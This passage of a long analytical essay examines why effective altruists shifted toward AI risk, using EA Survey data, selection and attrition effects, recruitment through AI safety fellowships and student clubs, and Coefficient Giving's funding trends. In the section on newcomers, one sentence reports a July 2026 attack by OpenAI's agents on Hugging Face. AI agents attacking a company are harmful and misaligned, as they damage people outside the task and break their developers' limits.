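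| Near-term causes that help people | 36.6% | 29.6% | 45.8% |
| Near-term causes that help animals | 24.3% | 26.1% | about 22% |

Other causes got 10.0%. The first column adds up to more than 100% because each average includes only the people who entered a figure for that area. The last figure for animals is calculated from the other two in its row because the survey reports do not give it.

Engagement predicted these answers better than age, gender, ethnicity or years in the movement. The largest gap between highly engaged and less engaged members was over helping people alive now, which the highly engaged favoured less by 16 percentage points. They favoured longtermist causes more by 9 points, and helping animals accounts for some of the remaining difference. Deeper involvement therefore seems to be linked more to moving away from global health than to moving towards any other single cause.

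AI risk and animal welfare are also the only causes whose ratings rose between 2022 and 2024, and both have risen since they first appeared in the survey. Factors specific to AI, such as rapid technical progress or the money available for safety work, might explain the rise of AI risk but not that of animal welfare. A general willingness to follow unusual arguments would explain both, as would the departure of people with more conventional priorities.

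The 2022 survey is an awkward baseline because it ran in November and December, and FTX went bankrupt and OpenAI released ChatGPT just before or during it. Some respondents were already reacting to both events. The published trends are also not entirely consistent. Rethink Priorities described nuclear security as rising sharply after 2020 in its analysis of the 2022 data, but as declining from a 2020 peak in its analysis of the 2024 data.

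### AI risk rose while longtermism did not

The survey used the same statement about the long-term future in 2022 and 2024, and agreement with it fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, while support for prioritizing AI risk rose. If longtermism were the main reason for worrying about AI, both should have moved in the same direction.

Many members may now worry about AI mainly because of the danger to people already alive. One reader of the 2024 results asked why anyone would still classify AI risk as a longtermist cause when so many effective altruists expect the danger within ten years.

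David Moss, who manages the survey team, cautioned against this reading. He pointed out that the 2024 report did not classify any cause as longtermist. In earlier years the team had used "longtermist" as a convenient label for causes that the same people tended to support, though people may support them for different reasons. He also cited two links between AI risk and longtermism. Respondents who rated AI risk highly gave almost twice as much to the longtermist area as those who rated it low, and less to both near-term areas. People who agreed that the long-term future matters most were much more likely to prioritise AI.

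The evidence about resources is weaker than it looks, because the label on that area included "global catastrophic risks". Someone who fears that AI will kill her children would probably put AI there even if she cared little about the far future. The link with the explicit statement is better evidence, and it shows that longtermists are still the most likely to support work on AI risk. This can be true even if most of the cause's new support comes from other people.

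A tenth of a point is also a very small change. It is safe to conclude that growing belief in longtermism did not drive the increase in concern about AI after 2022, because there was no such growth among respondents.

### Does engagement change people's views?

Members usually say that more engaged people are more concerned about AI because they encounter the arguments more often. The 2019 results are consistent with this explanation, since highly engaged people were more likely to have switched causes.

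The link could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to get involved. Someone who wants to distribute bed nets, by contrast, can join a large health charity outside effective altruism. In the supplementary survey, nearly a third of respondents thought they probably would not have joined if the movement had not been working on the causes that interested them at the time. People evidently choose the movement partly for its causes, and also choose causes after joining.

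The engagement scale adds to the effect, because its examples of high engagement are leading a group and working for an effective altruist organisation. A reader of the 2022 results objected that supporters of global health, who often have careers elsewhere and give money, count as less engaged even if they are just as committed. The 2024 data support this description: 42% of highly engaged respondents said their main approach was full-time work on an important cause, compared with 12% of the less engaged, who were more likely to rely on giving. Moss agreed that engagement and commitment differ, but replied that respondents who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge also leaned more towards longtermist causes than those who had not. This is surprising if the scale alone creates the pattern, because the pledge is a promise to give away money.

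People who dislike the movement's direction may also leave, making it look as if engagement had persuaded those who remain. Rethink Priorities' *Engagement* illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary trait, being "jazzy". If jazzy people are unusually engaged in one year's survey, the trait may encourage engagement, or the result may reflect who has left the movement or stopped filling in surveys.

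Some evidence suggests that people leave over causes. In 2019, a difference in cause preferences was the second most common reason respondents gave for having become less interested in effective altruism over the previous year. In 2024, people who gave AI risk a higher priority tended to be more satisfied with the community. Among supporters of global health, satisfaction was highest for those who gave that cause a middling priority and lower for those who gave it top priority.

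However, dissatisfied people do not always leave. In 2024, survey respondents estimated how likely they were to still be involved in three years, and supporters of AI risk and of global health gave similar answers. Only strong supporters of climate change seemed clearly less likely to stay. The survey missed people who had already left, so its results are reassuring only about those who remained.

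The 2020 survey partly separates the effect of exposure from that of selection. Among people who had joined in the same year, the more engaged were still more longtermist, so length of membership does not explain the difference. Among people at the same level of engagement, longer-standing members held views fairly similar to those of recent arrivals. If exposure alone converted people, the longer-standing members should have differed more. The exception was at the highest level of engagement, where recent arrivals supported near-term causes more than longer-standing members did. Moss observed that this is roughly what one would see if supporters of near-term causes were dropping out, though he thought it odd that this would happen only among the most engaged.

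The 2024 figures suggest that the growing share of highly engaged respondents did little by itself to raise the survey's average support for longtermist causes. Highly engaged respondents gave these causes 9.2 percentage points more than other respondents did. If the highly engaged went from 44% to 57% of the sample and neither group changed its views, the average would rise by only about 1.2 points. Moss also reported that support for work on AI risk grew among both more and less engaged respondents between 2019 and 2022. Ageing would, if anything, have lowered support for longtermist causes, because the median respondent's age rose from 25 in 2014 to 31 in 2024, and younger people leaned more towards these causes in the 2022 data.

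### The people who cannot be followed

Rethink Priorities can match people across surveys if they log in to retrieve their earlier answers or give the same email address again. About 3,200 of the 2022 respondents could in principle be traced this way, but roughly 2,470 of them, or 77%, did not appear in the 2024 data. Some had left effective altruism, others had skipped the survey, and others had used a different address. The total number of respondents also fell by about 40%, to 2,078.

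With so many people missing, a slight difference between them and those who stayed is enough to move an average. Agreement with longtermism fell by a tenth of a point. If the missing 77% had been just 0.13 points more longtermist than the people who stayed, and the new respondents resembled those who stayed, the average would have fallen by that much even if nobody who stayed had changed their mind. Small rises in the rating of AI risk could be explained the same way.

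Moss has already used the matched data to test a similar claim about politics. The share of respondents who called themselves left-wing, rather than centre-left, fell between 2022 and 2024, and one reader suggested that left-wingers had quit over the movement's scandals. Of the left-wing respondents in 2022, 77% could not be found in the 2024 data, barely more than the 73% of the centre-left and 74% of the centre. Of the 228 left-wing respondents who could be followed, 27% had moved to the centre-left, while few people moved the other way. Changes in how people described themselves therefore explained the trend better than departures did.

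Researchers can follow roughly 730 people from 2022 to 2024, four times as many as in the panel of 184. The same comparison for AI risk would show whether its supporters and doubters dropped out at different rates, and how much those who stayed changed their views after ChatGPT's release. It still wouldn't show much about what new arrivals believed before they encountered the movement, because someone would have to ask them as they joined.

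### Which explanations gain support

Between 2015 and 2017, AI risk rose as a priority partly because members changed their minds, not only because worried people replaced unworried ones. Among the panel members, who answered twice, five times as many raised AI into their leading causes as dropped it. This fits members' own explanation, but it doesn't show that arguments persuaded them. People who answered twice probably had more friends in the movement than most members did, and those friends may have influenced them.

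There is also some evidence that recruiting and social ties influenced people's priorities. In 2019, members of LessWrong were 20 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar respondents to choose the long-term future as their broad cause, and people who had received career coaching from 80,000 Hours were 15 points more likely. But both groups may have been worried about the long-term future before they joined LessWrong or applied for coaching. All the factors in the analysis, including group membership, engagement, politics and diet, together explained only about 15% of the variation in people's choices, so most of the disagreement among effective altruists has some other source.

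The suspicion that poverty was only a public face has the least support. Many people did move from poverty to AI, as it predicts, but a survey of members can't show what leaders intended. If global health were mainly a way to attract newcomers, committed members should have largely abandoned it by 2024. Highly engaged respondents did give it less than others did, but they still wanted 30% of the movement's resources to go to near-term help for people.

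## How people are recruited and who stays

Most people decide to work on AI risk gradually. A typical newcomer hears about it from a friend or a website, joins a reading group or an online course, goes to a conference or talks to a careers adviser, wins a place on a research fellowship and then looks for a job. Many skip a step, and most never reach the last one. Applicants are selected at nearly every stage, so people who work in AI safety may agree about AI partly because the programmes preferred applicants who already held those views.

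### First contact and later friendships

The best figures on first contact come from the 2024 EA Survey, which covers effective altruists and describes the committed ones better than the rest. Asked where they first heard of effective altruism, 17.9% of respondents said a personal contact, 15.8% said 80,000 Hours and 12.7% said a book, article or blog post. LessWrong's share fell from 39.1% in 2014 to single digits by 2024. The share for 80,000 Hours rose from between 3% and 5% in 2014 and 2015 to 24.6% among the people who had joined most recently. LessWrong's founder feared AI, and 80,000 Hours ranks it as the world's most pressing problem, so newcomers by either route were likely to meet the subject early.

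The survey team also read 1,196 written answers to see whether outreach had played a part. Active outreach, such as an advertisement, a student group or a talk by a prominent member, was involved in 31.2% of cases. In another 24.0%, people had come across a book or article that effective altruists had produced, without anyone promoting it to them. The remaining 44.8% had heard of the movement in other ways, such as from a friend or an outsider's news article, though the friend may once have answered an advertisement.

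Personal contact seems to matter more for getting involved in effective altruism than for first hearing of it. Highly engaged respondents were only slightly more likely than others to have first heard of it from someone they knew (19.9% against 15.6%). But when asked what had been important in getting them involved, 60.9% of the highly engaged chose personal contact with effective altruists, compared with 26.5% of the less engaged. Local and university groups show a similar gap, at 40.5% against 19.0%. Less engaged respondents were more likely to credit GiveWell or Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex, both of which people can read on their own.

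These gaps would appear if friendships drew people in, but also if committed people made more friends by going to more events. The conference figures can't distinguish between these explanations, because attending EA Global is one of the survey's examples of considerable engagement.

80,000 Hours also advertises the survey, so the results overstate the site's importance. When the team excluded respondents who had reached the survey through 80,000 Hours, the share who had first heard of effective altruism there fell from 15.8% to 11.5%, and the share who called it important for getting involved fell from 59.2% to 53.2%. The site dropped to third place on the first question and stayed top on the second. The lower figures are probably too low, because people who discovered effective altruism through 80,000 Hours are also the most likely to find the survey link in its newsletter. The same check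 nearly halved Astral Codex Ten's share of first contacts, from 8.4% to 4.6%.

### Courses, workshops and fellowships

Introductory courses mainly require time. BlueDot Impact's courses take 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. BlueDot grew out of reading groups that a handful of people at Cambridge started in 2021 because they wanted to work on AI safety and couldn't find a course. It now claims more than 10,000 alumni.

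The next stage brings people together in person. Effective altruists might go to EA Global or book a career conversation with 80,000 Hours, and AI safety has similar programmes. ML4Good (2026) runs bootcamps for about 20 people, who pay their own travel costs. It looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as completing a BlueDot course or attending a university group's events. Kairos (2026), a nonprofit that supports student groups and runs training programmes, expected to hold six workshops of about 30 people each between June and November 2026. It considers short workshops the best method it knows for getting people who are already familiar with the arguments to switch to full-time work.

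Research fellowships are much harder to enter. SPAR, which Kairos runs, pairs each participant with a mentor for a research project and accepts people who can only work part-time. It received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people, or about one in twelve. MATS is full-time and has offices in Berkeley and London. For 12 weeks in summer 2026, it offered each fellow a mentor, housing, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 worth of computing.

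MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of that summer's data, tracks applicants through the selection process. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed a first screening by a language model. A language model also scored applicants on research, technical and other skills, and these scores cut the number to 804. Mentors put 189 of these on their ranked lists. MATS made offers to 126 of them, or 5.7% of all applicants, and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

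The application also tested people's beliefs by asking them to rank risks from AI and scoring each ranking from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched a reference order. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 15.1% of the applicants with scores in the top fifth and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. A randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom they did not rank about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

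Most of the difference arose before mentors chose anybody, and the formula for the largest research track gave no weight to how applicants ranked risks: half the weight went to research skills, 35% to technical skills and 15% to soft skills. The pattern looks like selection for belief, and the analysis recommends keeping the ranking question as a quick screen, but applicants who knew the field well enough to give the expected order may simply have been better prepared in other ways. Whatever the reason, those who got through held views closer to the reference order than the average applicant did, even before the fellowship began. A survey that found wide agreement about AI risk among fellows would therefore be little evidence of how persuasive the fellowship was.

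Contacts help at this stage too. MATS (2026), an overview of the same data, reports that references from people at AI safety organisations predicted selection better than any other kind. Luck also plays a large part. Applicants' answers on their forms explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. In three cohorts, a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' ratings, though this may be partly because weak coders rarely got in.

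*My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an applicant with no background in machine learning whom eight of nine research streams turned down, along with two other fellowships, before the ninth stream made an offer. People who fail often try again: 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, or 26%, had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*

### Why an employment rate is not an effect

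The programmes publish impressive figures on what their alumni do next. The table also includes LASR Labs, a full-time research programme in London, whose figure comes from a post inviting applications.

| Programme | What it offers | What it reports about later work |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot | Courses of 25 to 40 hours | 25% of graduates in "impactful roles" within six months |
| Kairos | SPAR, workshops, support for student groups | About 80 people in full-time posts at core AI safety organisations |
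| MATS | Full-time fellowship with a mentor and stipend | 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 working on AI safety or security |
| LASR Labs | Full-time research, usually leading to a paper | 90% of alumni gone on to AI safety or security |

BlueDot's 25% depends on what counts as impactful, and Kairos does not say how many participants its 80 came from. A larger problem with all four is that some participants might have found jobs in AI safety without the program. Suppose 100 people complete a fellowship and 70 of them get such jobs. If 50 of the 100 would have done so anyway, the fellowship produced only 20 of the 70 jobs, and its 70% employment rate mainly reflects whom it admitted. At a hypothetical cost of $50,000 per person, a donor would pay about $71,000 per job counting all 70, but $250,000 counting only the 20 the fellowship produced.

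Even 20 may overstate the gain, because employers might have filled those posts with someone else. If they would have found an equally good candidate for 15 of them, the field has gained five good hires. The calculation can also understate the gain. If the 50 people who would have got in anyway start work six months sooner, the field gains 25 person-years of work that is not counted in the employment rate. Fellowships also save employers from screening hundreds of strangers.

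Many fellows would probably have entered the field without the programme. In an earlier survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend, and people that keen are likely to have kept trying. The alumni who answer such surveys are also the more successful ones. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. Only the first clearly makes someone a better researcher, while a stronger CV may just help someone get chosen over another candidate.

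BlueDot, Kairos, MATS and LASR Labs had all published outcome figures by mid-2026, but none had published a comparison with the applicants it turned away. The obvious comparison group is the applicants who nearly got in. Because selection involves so much luck, the last person admitted and the first person refused should be about equally able, so a gap between their later careers would be a reasonable estimate of the programme's effect. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

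The MATS waiting list could provide a rough comparison. If 70% of the 126 people with offers and 50% of the 63 on the list were working in AI safety two years later, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 35. That would be enough to show that the fellowship helped, but too imprecise to show whether it was good value. It would also somewhat overstate the fellowship's effect, because people with offers ranked higher to begin with. Comparing only people just above and just below the cutoff would reduce this bias, but it would include fewer people and so would need data from several programmes.

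Programme organisers reply that mentors volunteer their time and insist on choosing their own fellows, that important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that the danger leaves no time for experiments. These are fair objections to admitting people by lottery, but not to checking what applicants who narrowly missed admission last year are doing now. A better objection is that a few exceptional fellows may account for most of a programme's value, and comparing applicants just above and below the admission cutoff would miss them. However, exceptional fellows are also the most likely to have succeeded without help.

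A job in the field may not reduce the risk, either. An earlier report by MATS listed three alumni who described their work as AI capabilities, meaning they helped make AI systems more powerful. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the main stage in building a language model. The number is small, but it includes only alumni who chose that label themselves.

### Do newcomers bypass effective altruism?

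People can now go from a computer science degree to a job in AI safety with little contact with effective altruism. MATS advertised its summer 2026 fellowship on a mailing list for academics who study language technology, and applications to it have risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. Kairos says many recent applicants to its programmes trace their interest to events such as the arrival of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model or the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face. Many of the extra applications were weak, Kairos says, but the number of strong ones also grew.

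If those applicants are right about their own motives, visible advances and accidents are now bringing in people who haven't spent years on forums. That supports the view that evidence persuades people. But their arrival also depends on recruiting, because the programme that drew 6,000 applicants needed someone to fund it.

The institutions remain much closer to effective altruism than many of their applicants may be. When Kairos was founded in 2024, it took over a mentoring scheme for campus organisers that had recently split from the Centre for Effective Altruism. Open Philanthropy later made it responsible for funding the organisers of AI safety groups, according to Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*. In 2026 Kairos raised $50 million for two years from the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving. Transformer, which has the same main funder, reports that a close-knit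 group of donors aligned with effective altruism also pays for much of the field's training, including MATS and another programme, ARENA.

Personal connections also matter in hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. A newcomer who has never identified as an effective altruist may still need a reference from someone who does. We don't know how many fellows identify with the movement, so we can say only that the direct routes bypass its meetings and perhaps its philosophy, but so far still rely on its money.

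### Student clubs

University groups recruit people before they have settled on a career. In 2025 Kairos said the network of AI safety groups it supports had grown from a few dozen to nearly 100, with more than $1.4 million in grants. In *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, Chin and Rodskog (2026) counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities and announced a project to find founders for the rest. They cite a 2023 survey in which people working on catastrophic risks named university groups more often than any other influence on their careers.

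The best groups do place people in AI safety roles. Georgia Tech's placed more than 15 members in the 2025–26 academic year, though *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* (Khire, yix and colleagues, 2026) calls that year an outlier. People who helped to run the group wrote the retrospective, and a group that had placed nobody would be less likely to publish one.

On Chin and Rodskog's list, the University of Pennsylvania is one of the universities without an AI safety group, but it has an effective altruism club. *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, an April 2026 article in the student publication 34th Street Magazine, reports from the club's first general meeting after its revival. The club's president, Hazem Hassan, began with poverty. He told the audience that training one guide dog in America cost about $40,000 in 2013, while surgery to reverse the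 effects of trachoma, an eye disease, cost less than $20 in Africa. The same money could therefore save 2,000 people's sight.

Hassan was thinking of giving up his plan to become an entrepreneur and donate his income, so that he could work on AI safety. He was moved by a forecasting study in which, according to the magazine, even sceptical forecasters gave a 7.6% chance that by 2100 AI would kill more than half of humanity or make life miserable for most of it. He compared this to a game in which two people each pick a number from one to 13, and half of humanity dies if they match. A meeting that opens with blindness while its organiser worries about AI resembles the staged introduction that Michael Plant criticised in 2017. But Hassan probably didn't intend to hide his concern, since he spoke freely about AI to a magazine that his fellow students read.

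Other students the magazine interviewed had met the arguments while still at school. In 2022 the Atlas Fellowship chose 100 people aged 13 to 19 from more than 4,000 applicants and offered scholarships of up to $50,000, with money from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund. Evan Osgood attended for 12 days in a former sorority house in Berkeley, where a presentation by alignment researchers convinced him that the problem was serious. He now researches language model security at Penn. Samuel Ratnam went from Atlas to Non-Trivial, another programme for teenagers, and said its worksheets felt as if they "indoctrinate you into an ideology". He later returned as a facilitator and tried to win others over to AI safety.

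Critics think this puts unfair pressure on people who are too young to judge the arguments. A sixteen-year-old who flies to California at a donor's expense, hears that civilisation is at stake and might receive $50,000 will find it hard not to be impressed. Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the effective altruism club at the University of Toronto, described a milder form of pressure. The Centre for Effective Altruism gave grants to her club and put her in touch with mentors who, she felt, tended to proselytise. She thought it was hard to introduce the ideas without implying that students should base their careers on them. She resigned, saying, "I didn't enjoy how instrumental I felt."

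The complaint is older than the revived Penn club. In July 2023 the *Washington Post* reported that Stanford students worried about extinction had started an AI alignment club, and that wealthy donors were paying for such groups at elite universities. Funding has grown since then, and the groups now focus more often on AI safety than on effective altruism in general.

Organisers do not deny that they want to change people's careers. Hassan said that he could do more good by convincing others than by working alone, and that he also hoped the club would be "a place for us to have fun". Members generally see the urgency as a consequence of the danger. If AI really might kill everyone within ten years, waiting until students are older would not be kind. That answer justifies telling students about the risk, but not attaching a large scholarship to the lesson or leaving out informed people who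 disagree. The charge is strongest against paid programmes for schoolchildren and weak against a club that offers adults cheap pizza and lets them leave, as Lin did.

The magazine spoke to only a few people, most of them either committed or hurt, and was unlikely to interview students who went to two meetings and lost interest. A fairer test of any club is whether it tells students their odds of success. Chin and Rodskog write that it is not uncommon for top talent to go from vague interest to a full-time job in 6 to 12 months. MATS rejects or waitlists about 94% of applicants. Both statements can be true, but a student who hears only the first may make a bad decision. Kairos has noticed more newcomers taking what it calls highly risky steps, such as dropping out of university.

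### Who is under-represented

Respondents to the 2024 EA Survey were 68.8% men, 26.3% women and 75.0% white. The share of white respondents had fallen from 83.4% in 2018, while the gender balance had hardly changed. Nearly 30% of those who named a university had attended one ranked in the world's top 25. Only 4.5% of respondents placed themselves on the political right.

How people find the movement varies by gender and race. About 25% of women first heard of it from someone they knew, compared with 15.2% of men, while men were two or three times as likely to come through LessWrong or Astral Codex Ten. Among non-white respondents, 22.4% came through 80,000 Hours, compared with 13.4% of white respondents. The long decline of LessWrong and the growth of 80,000 Hours should have made newcomers more varied, and recent arrivals do include more women and more non-white people than earlier ones.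 But the same pattern would appear if women joined at a steady rate and left sooner than men, and the published figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

This may not hold for AI safety, where most of the routes above favour people with technical training. Three quarters of the applicants to MATS's summer 2026 fellowship chose its empirical research track.

A former Atlas participant, whom 34th Street Magazine calls Alice to protect her from reprisals, thinks the demographics of effective altruism explain its priorities. She says rich white men worry about AI because it is the only thing that threatens them. There is little evidence for this within the movement, where a survey found that gender and ethnicity predicted respondents' choice of causes less well than their level of engagement did. But the survey can't test her idea properly, because women who found the preoccupation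 with AI absurd would mostly not have joined the movement.

### Why people leave

Alice pulled back because of how men treated her. On the last night of the fellowship, an instructor took her aside, set a timer and argued that biological differences might explain why men did better in logical pursuits and in effective altruist circles. She was in tears when the timer went off. Two other men had sought her out during the programme to challenge her views. *34th Street Magazine* connects her story with a 2023 *Time* article that documented seven accounts of sexual harassment, coercion and assault in the movement.

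Brian Berkey, a Penn professor who has given to the global poor since he was a student, told the magazine that every social movement has bad members, but conceded that this one had often failed to condemn them. Hassan suggested that something about effective altruism contributed, because a community that prides itself on hearing out any idea will also hear out offensive ones. Hassan's explanation fits Alice's account better, since the instructor presented the conversation as a test of her rationality. Individual cases cannot show how often such things happen or how many women leave because of them.

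Disagreement about causes has the best survey evidence of any reason for leaving. It was the second most common reason among respondents who had lost interest by 2019. Isolation probably matters too. In the 2019 survey, 60.7% of the most engaged respondents could ask more than ten people in the movement for help or advice, compared with fewer than 2% of those with moderate engagement or less. In 2024, 54.5% of less engaged respondents said that no source on the survey's list had led to a valuable new connection in the past year, compared with 12.6% of the highly engaged. Among all respondents, that figure rose from 12.2% in 2020 to 30.6% in 2024. People with few friends in a movement have less to lose by leaving, but people who are already drifting away also make fewer friends.

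Others give up because they can't get into a fellowship. Some finish an introductory course believing that a few more will make them researchers, then apply to one fellowship after another without success. SPAR takes about one applicant in twelve and MATS one in seventeen, so this must be common, though rejected applicants rarely appear in anyone's statistics. Fear also wears some people down. Hassan said that many people in the movement have mental health problems and compared their situation to believing that the whole world has cancer. He stayed, though he admitted that AI risk had made him less happy about the far future.

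Some people leave effective altruism to work on AI safety. When Hassan arrived at Penn and joined the effective altruism club's online chat, he found nobody there. By 2024 all the former organisers had either graduated or taken leave to work on AI safety.

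## Did funders and institutions lead the shift, and did other causes lose by it?

Supporters of global health and animal welfare often complain that AI risk has pushed their causes aside. Some mean that AI takes a larger share of the money than it did, while others mean that their own causes receive fewer dollars than before, or fewer than they would have if effective altruists had never taken up AI. If total funding grows, AI's share can rise without any other cause receiving less than before.

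| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 | 60 |
| Everything else | 90 | 240 |
| Total | 100 | 300 |
| Share of everything else | 90% | 80% |

Suppose total giving grows from 100 to 300, and the part that goes to AI safety grows from 10 to 60. The other causes' share falls from 90% to 80%, but the amount they receive rises from 90 to 240. Whether they lost money because of AI safety depends on what donors would have done without it. If donors would have given 280 to the other causes, those causes lost 40. If AI safety attracted new donors who also gave to other causes, such as bed nets, and those causes would otherwise have received only 200, they gained 40. Grant records can show shares and amounts, but any estimate of what donors would have done is partly a guess.

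### What the grant records show

Over effective altruism's first decade, global health received more money than all other causes combined, though not in every year. *Historical EA funding data* (2022), a volunteer's tally of public grant records, lists $2.6 billion since 2012, about 63% of it for global health. The tally leaves out the roughly 20% of Open Philanthropy's money that went to areas such as criminal justice reform. In 2019, by one estimate, AI still received only about $40 million of the $416 million that effective altruist donors gave. Global health received $185 million, less than half the total but more than any other cause.

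Other causes at Open Philanthropy were growing too, and no large one shrank steadily while AI grew. *Linear regressions of the annual amount granted by Open Philanthropy* fits a straight line to the foundation's inflation-adjusted yearly grants in each focus area from 2015 to 2021. Only three areas had a downward trend. The steepest decline, in science for global health, was less than $1 million a year, and the line explained only about 6% of the variation, so even that decline may be noise.

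Funding for nearly every cause fell after 2022. A reader used Rubens's *Historical EA funding data* (2025), which updates the earlier tally, to compare 2024 with 2022. Funding had fallen by 9% for global health, 13% for longtermist causes and 23% for animal welfare. Global health lost the most in dollars because it started with the most. The closure of the FTX Future Fund explains part of the fall in longtermist funding, but not much of the other declines.

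Rubens also concluded at first that AI and other longtermist causes were cutting into global health funding in 2025. Readers pointed out that Open Philanthropy's public database might be missing up to half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks, and that GiveWell expected to grant $350 million, about $155 million more than the spreadsheet implied. After adding the missing money, Rubens withdrew some of the original conclusions. Total funding no longer seemed to be falling, and GiveWell's funding looked steady, though it was not keeping pace with the total.

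Grant labels can also distort the totals. One reader of the 2022 tally calculated that Open Philanthropy had given AI only $1.8 million in the first part of that year. The compiler replied that this figure missed a March grant of more than $13 million, which was labelled both "AI" and "longtermism", because the foundation's download kept only the second label. Multi-year grants create false peaks and troughs, because the whole sum appears in the year of the award. *EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026) announced a website that combines the funders' records automatically. A reader soon noticed that it showed no grants from the largest funder after September, and Foerster fixed the error.

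These records exclude what AI companies and governments spend on safety, and they cover private donors poorly. Including company spending would raise AI's share, perhaps by a lot. But it would do little to show whether AI took money from other causes, because a company that cut its safety team would not donate the savings to malaria programs.

### Coefficient Giving since 2024

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, supplies most of the money in these records, so its own totals are the best guide to recent years. The AI and biosecurity figures below come from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The totals come from its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), in which Alexander Berger reports that the foundation directed over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50%. The 2024 total and the last two rows were calculated from those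 numbers.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $168 million | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |
| All causes | about $670 million | about $1 billion | not yet known |
| Everything except AI | about $500 million | about $650 million | not yet known |
| AI's share | about 25% | about 35% | not yet known |

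Real giving followed the same pattern as the invented example. AI's share rose by about ten percentage points in a year, while the other causes together received nearly 30% more money. The AI figure may be too low, since Coefficient Giving describes it as technical safety, security and field-building and does not mention policy. But uncounted AI grants would have had to increase by about $150 million in one year to account for all the growth in other causes.

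In 2026 AI will probably pass half of the total. If everything else stayed at $650 million, AI's share would be about 61%. For AI to stay at 35%, funding for the other causes would have to grow to nearly $1.9 billion. Coefficient Giving says it is also greatly increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare, but nothing suggests that the total for other causes will nearly triple. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI, as much as in all of 2025. Some of that money covers more than one year, so AI safety groups will spend less in 2026 than the amount committed. Redwood Research, for example, was recommended for more than $70 million over two years.

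Global health receives far more money than in 2015 or 2019, but it is less clear whether it receives more than in 2021. GiveWell (2026) reports that its grants rose by more than 20% in 2025, and *GiveWell Hits Record $418M in Grants* (Griffin, 2026) gives the total. But GiveWell had reported directing over $500 million in 2021, before several years of inflation. The two figures may not cover the same gifts, so neither a fall since 2021 nor a record in 2025 is certain.

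### Would other causes have received more?

Open Philanthropy's published plans for global health allow a partial test of whether other causes lost by the shift. In November 2021 it announced $300 million for charities that GiveWell recommended, up from $100 million the year before, and tentatively planned $500 million in each of the next two years. It did not carry out that plan. For 2026 it has set aside $175 million, according to GiveWell. That is more than its previous commitment but about a third of the yearly amount it had tentatively planned.

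AI was probably not the original reason. According to a machine-written summary on the Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, the foundation's assets fell by half before recovering, and FTX's collapse left gaps elsewhere in the movement. The foundation's spending after the recovery is harder to explain without AI. In 2026 it approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will do alignment research, nearly as much as it set aside for all of GiveWell's recommendations that year. If its main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had never taken an interest in AI, some of this money would surely have gone to vaccines or bed nets.

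Some of the money might also have stayed invested. The couple have promised to give away most of their fortune, so a dollar spent on AI this year cannot be spent on vaccines in 2035. Grant records would not show this kind of displacement for a decade. Berger comes close to conceding the general point in the letter. The foundation tries to divide money so that an extra dollar does about as much good in one area as in another, and moves money when it does not. If its staff come to think better of AI while the total budget stays the same, other causes must get less. Berger writes that nearly every fund has a larger budget in 2026, which softens the effect, but that the foundation still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions".

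AI may also have brought in donors who would otherwise have given nothing. Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, more than double the year before. If interest in AI attracted some of these donors and they also gave to other causes, those causes gained. Nobody has published a breakdown that would show whether this happened.

The shift toward AI may have hurt other work on catastrophes. Rubens's quick count of Open Philanthropy's grants suggested that AI money had come on top of fairly steady funding for other global risks. A reader doubted this because ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, had cut back massively and two other research groups on existential risk had shrunk. Rubens replied that the count left out other funders. Biosecurity has clearly done well at Coefficient Giving, so AI did not displace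 every other cause, but small groups that study neither AI nor pandemics have more reason to feel displaced than the steady totals suggest.

### Did money or opinion move first?

If funders led the shift, members should have changed their minds after the money arrived. The surveys are too infrequent to show exactly when opinions changed, but they can rule out some explanations.

| Date | Decision | What members thought |
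|---|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | Open Philanthropy starts funding work on AI risk; 80,000 Hours ranks it first | People surveyed in both 2015 and 2017 moved towards AI |
| February 2022 | FTX Future Fund opens | The long-term future was already the most popular broad area in 2019 |
| March 2025 | 80,000 Hours concentrates on AGI | AI risk and global health were level at the top in 2024 |
| October 2025 | William MacAskill publishes an essay on effective altruism and AGI | Last measured in 2024 |

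In 2015 and 2016 the institutions and the members moved at about the same time, and no survey between those years shows who moved first. The claim that institutions led is most plausible for this period, because members read what 80,000 Hours published and a new foundation with billions of dollars had just endorsed the cause. But the funding was modest, and global health was receiving several times as much.

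That is some evidence against the view that opinion simply follows money. But AI safety grants pay the salaries of people who go to the movement's conferences, while malaria grants buy bed nets, so a small AI grant could influence members' opinions more than a large malaria grant.

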